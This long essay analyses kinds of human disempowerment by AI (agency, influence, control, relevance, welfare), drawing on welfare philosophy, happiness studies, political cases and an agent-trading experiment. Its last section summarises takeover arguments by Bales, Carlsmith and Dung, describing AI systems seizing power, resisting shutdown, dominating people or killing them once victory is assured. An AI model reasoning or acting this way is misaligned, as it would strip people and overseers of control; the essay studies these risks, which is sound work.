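The labour share is a good guide to what would happen if a few workers left, provided that wages match what each worker adds. It doesn't show what would happen if all workers left. AI could move an economy from the middle column to the right-hand one, and greatly reduce the power of a general strike, without changing the labour share.

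The labour share can also fall while relevance stays the same. If one of a town's two bakeries closes, the night-shift baker at the other may have to accept lower pay because she has nowhere else to work, but the shop would still have no bread without her. Record profit margins, which Roytburg reports alongside the record low labour share, could partly reflect workers' weaker bargaining position.

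High employment wouldn't prove that people were relevant. In Restrepo's model, everyone could have a job even though the economy would keep growing without their work. Many people might still work in hotels, theatres and craft workshops because automating those jobs isn't worth the computing power.

Strikes provide more direct evidence, because they show what is lost when people stop working. If a dockers' strike used to close a port within a day and now delays only a tenth of its cargo, the dockers have lost relevance, even if the port employs as many of them as before and pays them more.

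## Welfare and its dependence on the other four

Suppose the dockers whose strike can no longer close the port go home for good on full pay. Nobody needs them any more, but their lives are not necessarily going worse. That depends on how people react to losing their work, control or say, and on what it means for a life to go well.

One of the dockers, Owen, has close friends, good health and a comfortable flat. He might have lost his agency, because he does whatever his AI assistant suggests each morning and no longer makes plans. Or he might still plan his own days but have no influence over his town, because an AI system makes every public decision and would decide the same way whatever the residents did.

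### Pleasure, desire and lists of goods

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long and how intense they are. On his view, neither loss harms Owen unless it makes his days less pleasant, for instance by boring him. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were more valuable than others by their nature, so that reading Shakespeare was worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill might say that Owen misses the higher pleasure of running his own life, but would still count only the pleasure as good for him.

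Desire theorists think people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not they bring it about themselves. If Owen wants a swimming pool and the system builds one without asking him, he is better off. But if he also wants a say in what the town builds, his lack of influence harms him even though he got the pool.

These theories have more trouble with a loss of agency, because an assistant that chooses Owen's activities may also shape his desires. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but makes users strongly want another dose every morning. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, people would have a reason to become addicted. An assistant could likewise make Owen want whatever it was about to give him.

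Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, or by asking what people would want if they were fully informed. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay only because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Owen may have the same trouble imagining a life he plans himself. But if only people's actual desires count, planning his days won't benefit him until he wants to.

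On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some philosophers add autonomy. If they are right, Owen is worse off in one respect when he stops making plans, even if he is content. He could still be better off overall if the assistant did enough for his health and friendships.

Few lists of what makes up welfare include influence itself, though some include things that require it. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Accomplishment requires some influence, because nobody accomplishes what would have happened anyway. But Owen could accomplish plenty by restoring an old boat, without having a vote on the town's taxes.

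Critics find list theories elitist, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Hybrid theories meet this objection by counting the goods on the list only when people want or enjoy them. On a hybrid theory, autonomy would not be good for Owen while he is indifferent to it.

Whether someone can lose agency without losing welfare therefore depends partly on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, a person can lose all agency and be no worse off. For someone who counts autonomy as part of welfare, losing agency always makes a person worse off in one respect, though other gains may outweigh the loss. None of these theories settles how people should treat each other. A hedonist could agree that Owen is no worse off and still think that nobody had a right to take the town's decisions away from him.

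### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. They would spend the rest of their lives attached to it without knowing it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because "we want to do certain things", not just to have the experience of doing them.

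Someone who plugs into the experience machine loses much more than influence, so the example doesn't establish that comfort without influence is bad for people. Her beliefs about her life are false, her friends don't exist and she never writes the novel. Owen, by contrast, has real friends and knows what runs the town. A closer comparison would be a machine whose users make genuine choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world. They would keep their agency and each other's company, and lose only their influence over the world outside. Many opponents of hedonism still object to this version, but it is much less repellent than the original.

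Experiments have also cast doubt on what Nozick's original thought experiment shows. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed it, telling participants that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. People who cared mainly about reality should have wanted to leave, but many preferred to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) argues that refusing Nozick's machine may reflect risk aversion and status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has.

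His scenario is also flawed, because leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the participants had ever known. Those who stayed may have been loyal to these people and not to the status quo in general. His participants were also all students. But later surveys that tried to remove the bias, partly by asking people to choose for a stranger, also found much more support for the machine.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers one reply called the "expertise objection", which holds that trained philosophers' judgments about such cases deserve more weight than those of survey respondents. That would help only if philosophers were less prone to status quo bias. Hedonists have another answer, which works even if everyone refuses the machine. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they care about the activity itself than when they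 are chasing pleasure, so a hedonist would expect happy people to care about more than happiness.

### Choice in a nursing home

Losing control or influence might make people miserable even if neither is part of welfare. Researchers usually measure welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, or by recording how they feel during the day, which a hedonist would care about most. Neither measure would detect a loss of autonomy that people didn't mind, and Claude's users often approved of conversations that had the potential to disempower them.

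Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described a well-known experiment on control in a Connecticut nursing home in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. These residents could make some choices, and each got a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

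According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more choice and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other floor. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the ratings came from staff and covered only 45 residents, about half of those eligible. Langer and Rodin also reported gains in alertness and activity.

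Eighteen months later, the researchers found that residents from the first floor were still doing better and that fewer of them had died. The claim about deaths made the study famous, but it rested on a miscalculation. Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants* that a correction the following year reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the original figure. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because the corrected result is compatible with a real effect as well as with none.

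His other criticism, which applies to all the results, is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individuals, to the two treatments. If one floor had kinder nurses or more sunshine, its residents might have become happier whatever the administrator told them. With only one floor per treatment, no statistical test can rule this out.

Later research is consistent with this but doesn't prove much more. In *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) combined 18 studies of aged care and found that residents' well-being had a correlation of 0.33 with their sense of autonomy and −0.16 with feeling controlled. The first correlation is fairly large for this kind of research and the second fairly small. Neither shows causation, since cheerful and healthy residents may feel freer, or staff may give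 them more freedom. They found only two randomised trials. Supporting autonomy reduced residents' anxiety in one and increased their physical activity in the other.

### Retiring from unemployment

A large German survey offers an unusual way to study the effect of not being needed, because it includes people who retire after years out of work. Retirement changes many things at once for someone with a job, but someone who has long been out of work has as much free time as before, much the same income and still no employer who needs her. The main change is that nobody expects her to have a job any more.

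*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011; journal version 2014) followed people through retirement between 1984 and 2009. Among 696 long-term unemployed people, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a 0–10 scale when they retired. Among 2,115 people who retired from jobs, it hardly changed, from 7.17 to 7.16, even though they had just stopped being useful to an employer.

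Hetschko and colleagues think unemployed people suffer because they fail to meet a social norm that people of working age should work. Retirement releases them from the norm without giving them anything useful to do. Other studies they review fit this explanation. In Britain, for example, the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs is narrower in regions with more unemployment, where being out of work is less unusual. In Switzerland, it is narrower where support for cutting unemployment benefits was lower.

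*Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed* (Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel, 2019) repeated the comparison with 2,163 people in 12 European countries, and separated people who had lost their jobs from those who had left by choice or agreement. The table shows the change in life satisfaction at retirement compared with the change for people who retired from a job, after adjusting for changes in health, income and other factors. The German rows are for people with no earlier long spell of unemployment.

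| Situation before retirement | Extra change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed, German men | +0.41 |
| Long-term unemployed, German women | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Unemployed after losing a job, 12 countries | +0.42 |
| Unemployed after leaving a job, 12 countries | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Permanently ill or disabled, 12 countries | +0.25 (not significant) |
| Home-makers, 12 countries | +0.12 (not significant) |

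The pattern makes more sense if people suffered from being unemployed when they and others thought they should be working. If they had suffered mainly from not being needed by an employer, retirement shouldn't have helped any of them. But some of the groups are small, including one of just 43 people who had left their jobs voluntarily, and unemployed people in Sweden, Belgium and Poland showed no gain in satisfaction when they retired. Ponomarenko and colleagues also didn't follow people who stayed unemployed, so they can't rule out that their satisfaction rose too, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

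Retirement also ends the search for work. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the German researchers put the gain in life satisfaction at about 0.3 points for a typical man and nearly 0.7 if he had been job-hunting. By comparison, marriage raises it by about 0.2. Some of the relief may therefore come from no longer writing applications and receiving rejections. The study covers only people who said they didn't intend to work again, so it doesn't show how retirement affects someone who still wants a job.

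Some of the harm from unemployment can last into retirement. The first German study found no lasting harm from unemployment just before retirement. But *Looking back in anger?* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2019) found that people who had lost their last job against their will were less satisfied in retirement, by more than their smaller pensions could explain. People who had influenced or initiated their own unemployment showed no such loss. The lasting loss seems to come from having had no control over how one's working life ended.

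The results also depend on how researchers measure welfare. For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues asked Germans to reconstruct a day, including how long each activity took and how it felt. Employed people enjoyed similar activities more than unemployed people did, but they spent hours at work, which few of them liked, so unemployed people felt about as good over the whole day. Hoang and Knabe (2021) found much the same in British diaries, in which employed people rated working and commuting among their least enjoyable activities. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they report that unemployed people enjoyed their days at least as much as employed people did, although they were much less satisfied with their lives. A strict hedonist could conclude that unemployment does little harm as long as people have enough money,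 while someone who thinks people's lives should match their aspirations would call it one of the worst things that can happen to them.

### A vote in Switzerland

Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose a law or force a vote on one, which lets researchers study whether political influence makes people happier. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, reported that people in cantons with more direct democracy had considerably higher well-being. They suggested that politicians in these cantons may stay closer to what voters want, and that people may value taking part whatever the result, which economists call procedural utility. Only the second explanation would make having a say good for people apart from what it gets them.

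The evidence came from a survey of more than 6,000 residents between 1992 and 1994. Stutzer and Frey (2000), in *Stärkere Volksrechte*, compared the answers with an index of each canton's democratic rights. But Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and they differ in many other ways. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and took account of language and religion. They found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they controlled for language, or within language groups. The original study may therefore have picked up a cultural difference between German speakers and their French- and Italian-speaking neighbours. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also found very little evidence of a robust link.

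This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the benefits of everyday choice, which includes two small randomised trials. But people in every canton can vote, so the studies compare citizens who have a lot of political influence with citizens who have somewhat more. They don't measure how people would feel if they lost all of it. Someone who barely notices an extra referendum might care a great deal if the government abolished elections.

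### From one person to everyone

No country has yet stopped needing its people, and employment figures show no large-scale replacement of workers by AI. Any forecast of how a whole population would cope with losing work or control therefore has to start from evidence about individuals who lost theirs while most people around them did not.

The findings about norms give some reason for optimism. If unemployment hurts less where it is common, it might hurt very little once nobody has a job. But the gap in happiness between people with and without jobs can also narrow because those with jobs become less happy, perhaps from fear of losing them. And norms may change more slowly than the economy. Long after employers have stopped hiring people, a man who lost his job to AI at fifty may still believe he ought to work.

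Retired people are also an imperfect model because most of them have a working life to look back on, and they live in a society that still needs their children. Nobody has studied people who grew up expecting that no one would ever need them.

Trials of unconditional cash, in which researchers give people money without requiring them to work, are a limited guide to how people would fare if nobody needed them. The trials raise people's income instead of holding it constant, they usually end after a few years, and the recipients' neighbours still go to work. Recipients can also still work, so the money adds to their options, whereas people whom nobody needed would have lost the option to work.

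The evidence from nursing homes may carry over more easily, because choosing one's own meals or caring for a plant doesn't depend on being useful to anyone. An AI-run society could offer many choices of this kind. If such choices are enough to keep people happy, though, a government could take away all their influence over public decisions and still get good results in a satisfaction survey.

To isolate the effect of losing work, researchers have to compare people whose incomes stay much the same. This condition is the hardest to carry over to a population that has lost its leverage, which can't count on keeping its income. The German retirees could do without an employer because the state paid their pensions with money from younger workers whom it still needed.

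## Cases in which the five come apart

The German retirees lived well without an employer, but their country still needed other people's work. In some lives, the five losses occur much more independently of each other. For example, a pet dog may live better than a soldier whose army would lose the war without men like him.

The table scores seven cases. One is the civilisation in Banks's science-fiction novels, which *A few notes on The Culture* describes as thirty trillion people living in comfort alongside very powerful AI systems called Minds. The scores for agency and welfare concern the person's own life. The scores for control, influence and relevance concern the country, household or civilisation, except in the last row, where they concern the bargains an AI delegate makes. All the scores are rough and absolute, and they describe each case as it stands, not how it may turn out.

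| Case | Agency | Influence | Control | Relevance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of a rich oil state | High in private life | Low: the ruler can ignore or punish critics | Low: citizens can't remove the ruler | Low: the state lives on oil, not on taxing their work | High |
| Constitutional monarch | Mixed: he may hold any opinion but can act on few in public | Some: ministers hear his views in private | Low: he signs what parliament passes | Low: a president could do the job | High |
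| Conscript in a total war | Low: he has aims, but the army decides what he does | Almost none alone, a great deal if many refuse to fight | Low: he can't choose the battle or go home | High: the army can't fight without men like him | Low: he is in danger and far from home |
| Voter in a large democracy | High | Almost none alone, decisive together | None alone, partial together: voters can dismiss a government | High, mainly as a worker and taxpayer | Fairly high on average |
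| Well-kept dog | Disputed | Some: if it barks at the door, someone opens it | Low: the owner decides where it lives | Low, apart from its company | High |
| Citizen of the Culture | High: nobody has to work | Disputed: everyone can vote, but machines carry out the results | Disputed: people couldn't overrule the Minds by force | Low: machines can do all the necessary work | Very high |
| Person with an aligned AI delegate | High: she tells it what she wants | High: other wishes would lead to other deals | Depends on whether she can stop a bad deal | Depends on what she has to offer | Depends on how well it bargains |

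### What the definitions rule out

If we score each of the five as present or absent, there are 32 combinations. Eight of them are impossible because they include control without influence, which leaves 24. *HumanAgencyBench* uses a wider definition of agency that includes shaping one's future. Under that definition, agency would also require influence, which would leave 20.

Relevance without influence is also nearly impossible. If a shop has no bread when its baker stays home, she can change what happens by staying home. But someone who is unable to withdraw can be relevant without having influence. Guards who need a prisoner's fingerprint to unlock his phone can press his finger to the screen, so they need him even though nothing he does makes a difference. A person can also be relevant to one matter and have no influence over another. The shop needs the baker for its bread, but she may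 have no influence over what it charges.

All the other combinations can occur, but some of them last only under particular conditions.

### Well off without being needed

The oil-state citizen, the monarch, the dog and the citizen of the Culture all live well, even though others would lose little if they stopped working. Somebody provides for them, by choice or because a rule requires it. An owner feeds her dog because she is fond of it, and English law also requires her to meet its needs. Dogs can't enforce that law, so it protects them only as long as enough people care about dogs.

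Kuwait shows how quickly such provision can fail. Its government employs more than 80% of working citizens, according to the World Bank's *Kuwait* (April 2026). Sheikh Meshal became emir in December 2023 and dissolved parliament five months later. The state has stripped more than 50,000 people of their nationality in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'* gives an earlier count of some 37,000 people, including at least 26,000 women, many of whom had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

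One of them, a grandmother who had been a citizen for more than 20 years, found out when a card payment for her exercise class failed because her bank account was frozen. Another, a retired civil servant, went without her pension for more than six months. The authorities promised that the women would keep their social benefits, but Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* found that they had lost access to essential services. Wealth may not have helped either, as Gulf media reported that a billionaire was among at least 415 people who lost their citizenship in October 2026.

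This doesn't prove that being needed would have protected the women. The government says it is fighting fraud, while some analysts think it wants a smaller electorate or a nation defined by blood. Most Kuwaitis kept their citizenship, and there is no sign that the state needed them more than it needed the women. The women's lack of control over the government seems to have mattered more directly, since people whom nobody needs are safer if they can still remove whoever provides for them. *Kuwait strips tens of thousands of citizens of nationality* (Semafor, 2025) reports that the revocations sped up after the emir dissolved parliament. Courts also sent former members of parliament to prison for criticising the authorities.

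A willing provider can also run short of money. In April 2026 the World Bank reported that war in the region had halted Kuwait's oil exports. It expected the government's deficit to reach 6.6% of national output that year. Kuwait has large reserves, but a government without any would have had to cut its spending.

Providing for people might also come to seem wasteful. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people might live in luxury for a long time, until a growing machine economy made land or energy scarce. A few dozen people living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. He called this one of the fuzzier parts of his story and thought it plausible that people would keep receiving a small income forever.

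### Needed and miserable

In the same interview, Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But a conscript's life can get very bad even though his army needs a million soldiers, because it can replace any one of them. Its commanders may therefore accept thousands of deaths to gain a few miles.

Relevance helps soldiers when they can refuse orders together. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in nearly half of France's divisions refused to attack again. The army executed a few dozen, but it also improved food and leave and postponed further large offensives. Misery is therefore unstable among people who are needed and can organise. Armies punish mutiny so severely because those in charge know this.

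Enslaved people on Caribbean sugar plantations produced great wealth for owners who depended completely on their labour, and force kept this arrangement in place for generations. Many owners found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep the existing ones alive. So those who depend on other people's labour have a reason to keep them working, but much less reason to treat them well if the workers can't leave or refuse.

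### Free in private life, powerless in public

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the United Arab Emirates rated their lives at 6.821 out of 10 on average in 2023–2025, and people in the United States at 6.816. The Emirates ranked fourth in the world for freedom to make life choices, according to Madhyamam's *UAE ranks 21st globally, first in Arab world in 2026 Happiness Report* (2026). That ranking is based on asking people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

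The two countries have very different political systems. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE bans political parties, and all authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. It scores 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties combined. The United States scores 81, its lowest ever, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

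The comparison has weaknesses. Foreigners make up the great majority of people in the Emirates, so the averages are weak evidence about its citizens, and people may answer cautiously where criticism is risky. Freedom House also reports significant restrictions on civil liberties there, so private freedom is limited too. Still, the figures suggest that a population can be satisfied with its private freedom while having almost no collective control.

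Duvenaud argues that people might lose such freedom if they lost relevance. Governments currently have to let people move around and manage their own affairs because people have to get to work. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear. Perhaps 30% or 40% of people would also have the time to block roads all day, and he thinks no state could tolerate that. Wiblin points out that this would make people stronger activists just as they are supposed to be losing power. Duvenaud agrees and says that this strength would lead governments to crack down.

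People with a lot of influence and no relevance would be in an unstable position, because a government could silence them without losing their work. But it might instead try to placate them, as Oman's sultan seems to have done.

### Influence without control

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Each customer wanted to rescue her own money, and few wanted the bank to fail. Together they had enormous influence, but they had no way to agree to stop. Full deposit insurance would have removed the reason to rush, so it would have been a welcome way to end this combination of influence without coordination.

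Someone whose AI agent bargains for her could also have influence without much control. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. One man ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. People's wishes affected what the agents traded, but nobody could step in.

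In parallel versions of the market, some people had a weaker model bargaining for them without knowing it. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. People didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger one's results and 11 the weaker one's, which could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales.

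Both models were trying to serve the people they represented, but alignment alone didn't ensure equally good deals. Anthropic recruited volunteers from its own staff and gave each $100, so the market is a poor guide to how much people might lose in a harsher one. The money also meant that everyone had something to offer. The dockers' strike no longer closes the port, so even the best delegate would have very little to threaten it with.

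### Together in control, alone almost powerless

About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election. No single vote decided it, but together the voters voted out the governing party, as they had in 2020. Their control was partial, because a president can break promises and voters must wait for the next election to respond.

An electorate could lose control of its government without any voter noticing a change in their own life. Suppose a country has 100 million voters and its officials start to falsify the count. The voters together lose the ability to dismiss their government, although each loses only a tiny chance of deciding an election. If researchers asked voters how much power they had personally lost, the answers would reflect almost none of the collective loss.

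Collective control can also fail even when votes are counted honestly. Each voter has little reason to study the candidates, and if enough people conclude that their votes don't matter, a small organised group can choose the government.

### Scores that depend on a theory

People in the Culture can vote, but it's unclear how much influence their votes give them. Anyone may propose a ballot on anything, and everyone it affects, human or machine, can vote. Yet machines usually carry out the decisions, and Banks writes that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short". He describes people aboard starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and the ships don't need humans at all.

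*The Culture novels as a dystopia* concludes that the Minds have deliberately deprived humans of any real influence. Banks's essay doesn't go that far. Ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight a war, and those that voted against it declared themselves neutral. If the Minds reliably carry out such votes, people have influence and, in one sense, a share in control. But if having control means keeping it even if the Minds come to want something else, people have none. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a kind owner's pets are unfree for the same reason.

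Whether a dog has agency depends on what it takes to form an aim. A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out and acts on that desire, which may be enough. If it must also care which of its desires moves it, it has no agency. Frankfurt called creatures that lack such concerns "wantons" and included all nonhuman animals among them. But on his theory, a conscript who wholeheartedly wants to fight makes his own decision even if refusing would mean prison, whereas on Raz's theory the decision isn't his own because he has no acceptable alternative.

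Theories of welfare disagree most about the Culture. A hedonist would rate its people's welfare as nearly perfect. Someone who counts accomplishment as part of welfare might rate it lower, because machines could do almost anything useful without them. Banks thought people hate feeling useless as much as feeling exploited, and that the Culture's people would find mere enjoyment slightly empty. They therefore take vicarious pride in Contact, the organisation that helps other civilisations. On a desire theory, this pride isn't enough for anyone who wants to be useful herself. A dog presumably has no such wish, so being useless may not make it worse off.

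### Whether ordinary people ever had control

A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* asked whether the Culture's people are empowered or pets, then asked the same about a typical person today. If ordinary people have never had much control, AI can't take much of it away.

Much of history supports this objection. Most people who ever lived had no say in who ruled them. Duvenaud observes that even democracies held no referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. But voters have sometimes had an indirect say. Britain's Labour Party campaigned on a non-nuclear defence policy in 1983 and lost heavily. An indirect say is much less than full control, but it is more than a subject of the emir of Kuwait has now.

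The objection is also more convincing for individuals than for groups. A single American voter has almost no control over her government, so she has almost none to lose, but the electorate has some control and could lose it.

The objection is largely right about control for people who have never had a vote. If an AI system replaced the emir, his subjects might control their government no less than they do today. But they could still lose their welfare, their freedom in private life, or the prospect of gaining control later. A French peasant in 1700 had no more control over the state than someone living under an all-powerful AI would have, but his descendants won the vote.

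How much AI would worsen people's prospects of gaining political control depends on why people won rights such as the vote. If states granted these rights mainly because they needed workers and soldiers, as Duvenaud thinks, people whom no state needs would have lost their main route to political control. If moral persuasion was a major reason, as New Zealand's early grant of the vote to women suggests, they could still try to persuade the people or AI systems in charge.

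## What arguments about AI takeover rely on

People would have to persuade AI systems, instead of kings or voters, only if AI systems were in charge. In takeover stories, AI systems gain that position by seizing power. Most writing on the subject is about whether they would do this. Much less is about what people would lose if they did, which is the question Bales takes up. He assumes that the AI systems in power won't care whether humans flourish, and considers three kinds of disempowerment that might follow.

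| Bales's term | What it means | Which of the five losses it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | Agency and control, since people serve the AI's aims instead of their own |
| Incapacitation | People lose the capacity to build good daily lives, for instance by finding food, shelter and friends | Agency, and usually welfare |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | Influence, and therefore control |

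The word "illegitimate" matters because some power over others is harmless. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. Bales also concentrates on power that AI systems actually use. AI systems that ran the army and the economy could plainly dominate people, so he thinks the harder question is whether they would.

### Two meanings of power

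A simple argument seems to lead straight from AI's gain to humanity's loss:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, presumably including people, will lose it.

Bales rejects this argument because "power" changes its meaning between the first two lines. The first line is true of illegitimate power-over, since domination requires someone to dominate. But the usual case for the second line is that AI systems will seek whatever helps them achieve their goals, such as money, energy and computers. That is power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, but the patients she cures can also do more.

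Measuring power in shares would rescue the argument, but only as a claim about relative loss.

### Two better arguments

Bales offers two arguments that avoid the mistake. In one, AI systems seek power over people to achieve their own goals. They might want people's labour, or want to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. Since they would be using this power for their own benefit, Bales thinks it would probably count as domination, even if some people gained from it.

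This argument works only if AI capabilities fall within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system couldn't overpower people, and a much stronger one would have little reason to rule them, because it could do their work better itself and they would pose little threat to it. If AI improves steadily, it may pass through the zone, but its rule over people might end once it had no more use for them. The zone might also not exist, if any system strong enough to overpower people would already have little reason to rule them.

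Bales does not list relevance among the losses, but in this argument AI systems have a reason to dominate people partly because people are useful to them. In the past, being needed may instead have protected people, as Duvenaud thinks. An AI system with no use for people would have less reason to rule them, but also less reason to avoid harming them.

In Bales's other argument, AI systems harm people by what they take or how they change the world, without having to give anyone orders. Acquiring resources deprives others when it involves theft or uses up a limited stock, but a better mining method can leave more metal for everyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock up ramps that the seekers could have used to get over their walls, although nobody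 had rewarded them for touching the ramps. The hiders gained by depriving the seekers, but hide-and-seek makes the teams opponents by design. A takeover argument has to show, among other things, that AI systems and people would be opponents in this way.

An AI system could take the resources people need even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to it, so the argument from resources doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. Taking those resources doesn't necessarily require force. In the earlier example of rent, AI systems left people with a tenth as much land just by outbidding them.

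The conclusion of both arguments, that people will lose their livelihoods or their influence over civilisation, depends on AI systems having goals of very broad scope. A system that has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute needs few resources. But a system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, never has enough, so it might work people to exhaustion, treat any small interference as a threat, or take resources that people need to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, thinks such a system might even try to use the atoms in people's bodies.

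Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and have unlimited ambitions. But he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He asks whether the following will be true by 2070:

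1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
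6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

In 2021 he gave the first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. He put the probability that all six were true at about 5%, which implies about 24% for the last three together. He raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Both estimates predate today's AI agents, and the first two premises now look more likely to be true.

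If the first four premises are true, people have lost control of some AI systems, but they need not have lost control of anything else. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. It harms the other town, but it doesn't try to gain power or resist correction. If the fifth premise is also true, people lose much more. Carlsmith compares their position to that of chimpanzees, who have been left out of the decisions that matter although no single human rules the world. People would lose collective influence, and therefore control.

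Carlsmith avoids the mistake that Bales describes by making the step from AI's power to humanity's loss a separate premise. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separate seeking power from obtaining it and from causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith supports his premise by pointing out that people would try to take back any power an AI system had seized. If the system resists shutdown, one side's gain in that contest is the other's loss.

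Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems would be sure to win. They might need computers they couldn't get, or people might detect them early and respond with bans, as people cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents. Humans and AI systems might also end up sharing power, but he doubts this would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more.

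The argument has another gap, between the fifth and sixth premises, which he addresses only briefly. Humanity could lose its influence to AI systems that then build a good future, perhaps because they are partly aligned. He doubts that intelligent systems would come to share good goals just because those goals are right, but he leaves other grounds for optimism largely unexamined. He is also concerned with people losing power by accident. He thinks they might be right to share power with AI systems one day, if they choose to do so knowing what it involves.

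The sixth premise is about the value of civilisation's future, so it leaves open how well people would live after a takeover. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* addresses this question by challenging the common assumption that a powerful AI would act against human welfare.

### Dung's five premises

Dung's shorter argument, which Leong shared, is that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it, and that people will build such AI if they can. On this argument, some of the AI will be misaligned, and some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity and succeed.

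The last premise is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only when it would succeed if it tried. Dung's first premise therefore already includes the claim that AI would win, which Carlsmith treats separately. Dung supports this claim by arguing that AI could surpass people at hacking, persuasion and strategy, think much faster, copy itself and gain access to vital infrastructure. These abilities are all forms of power-to, and they make an AI victory more plausible, but one commenter objected that an AI could be very capable without being certain to conquer humanity.

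Dung's fourth premise is about motive. He argues that a misaligned AI would try to disempower people once it was confident of winning without losing much, because people might interfere with almost any goal it had and they control resources it could use.

Dung defines disempowerment as a loss of influence and control, but he expects it to take the form of extinction, which would also end human agency, relevance and welfare. He argues that AI could use the resources people live on, that killing people would stop them from interfering, and that an AI that didn't need their labour would have no reason to keep them alive.

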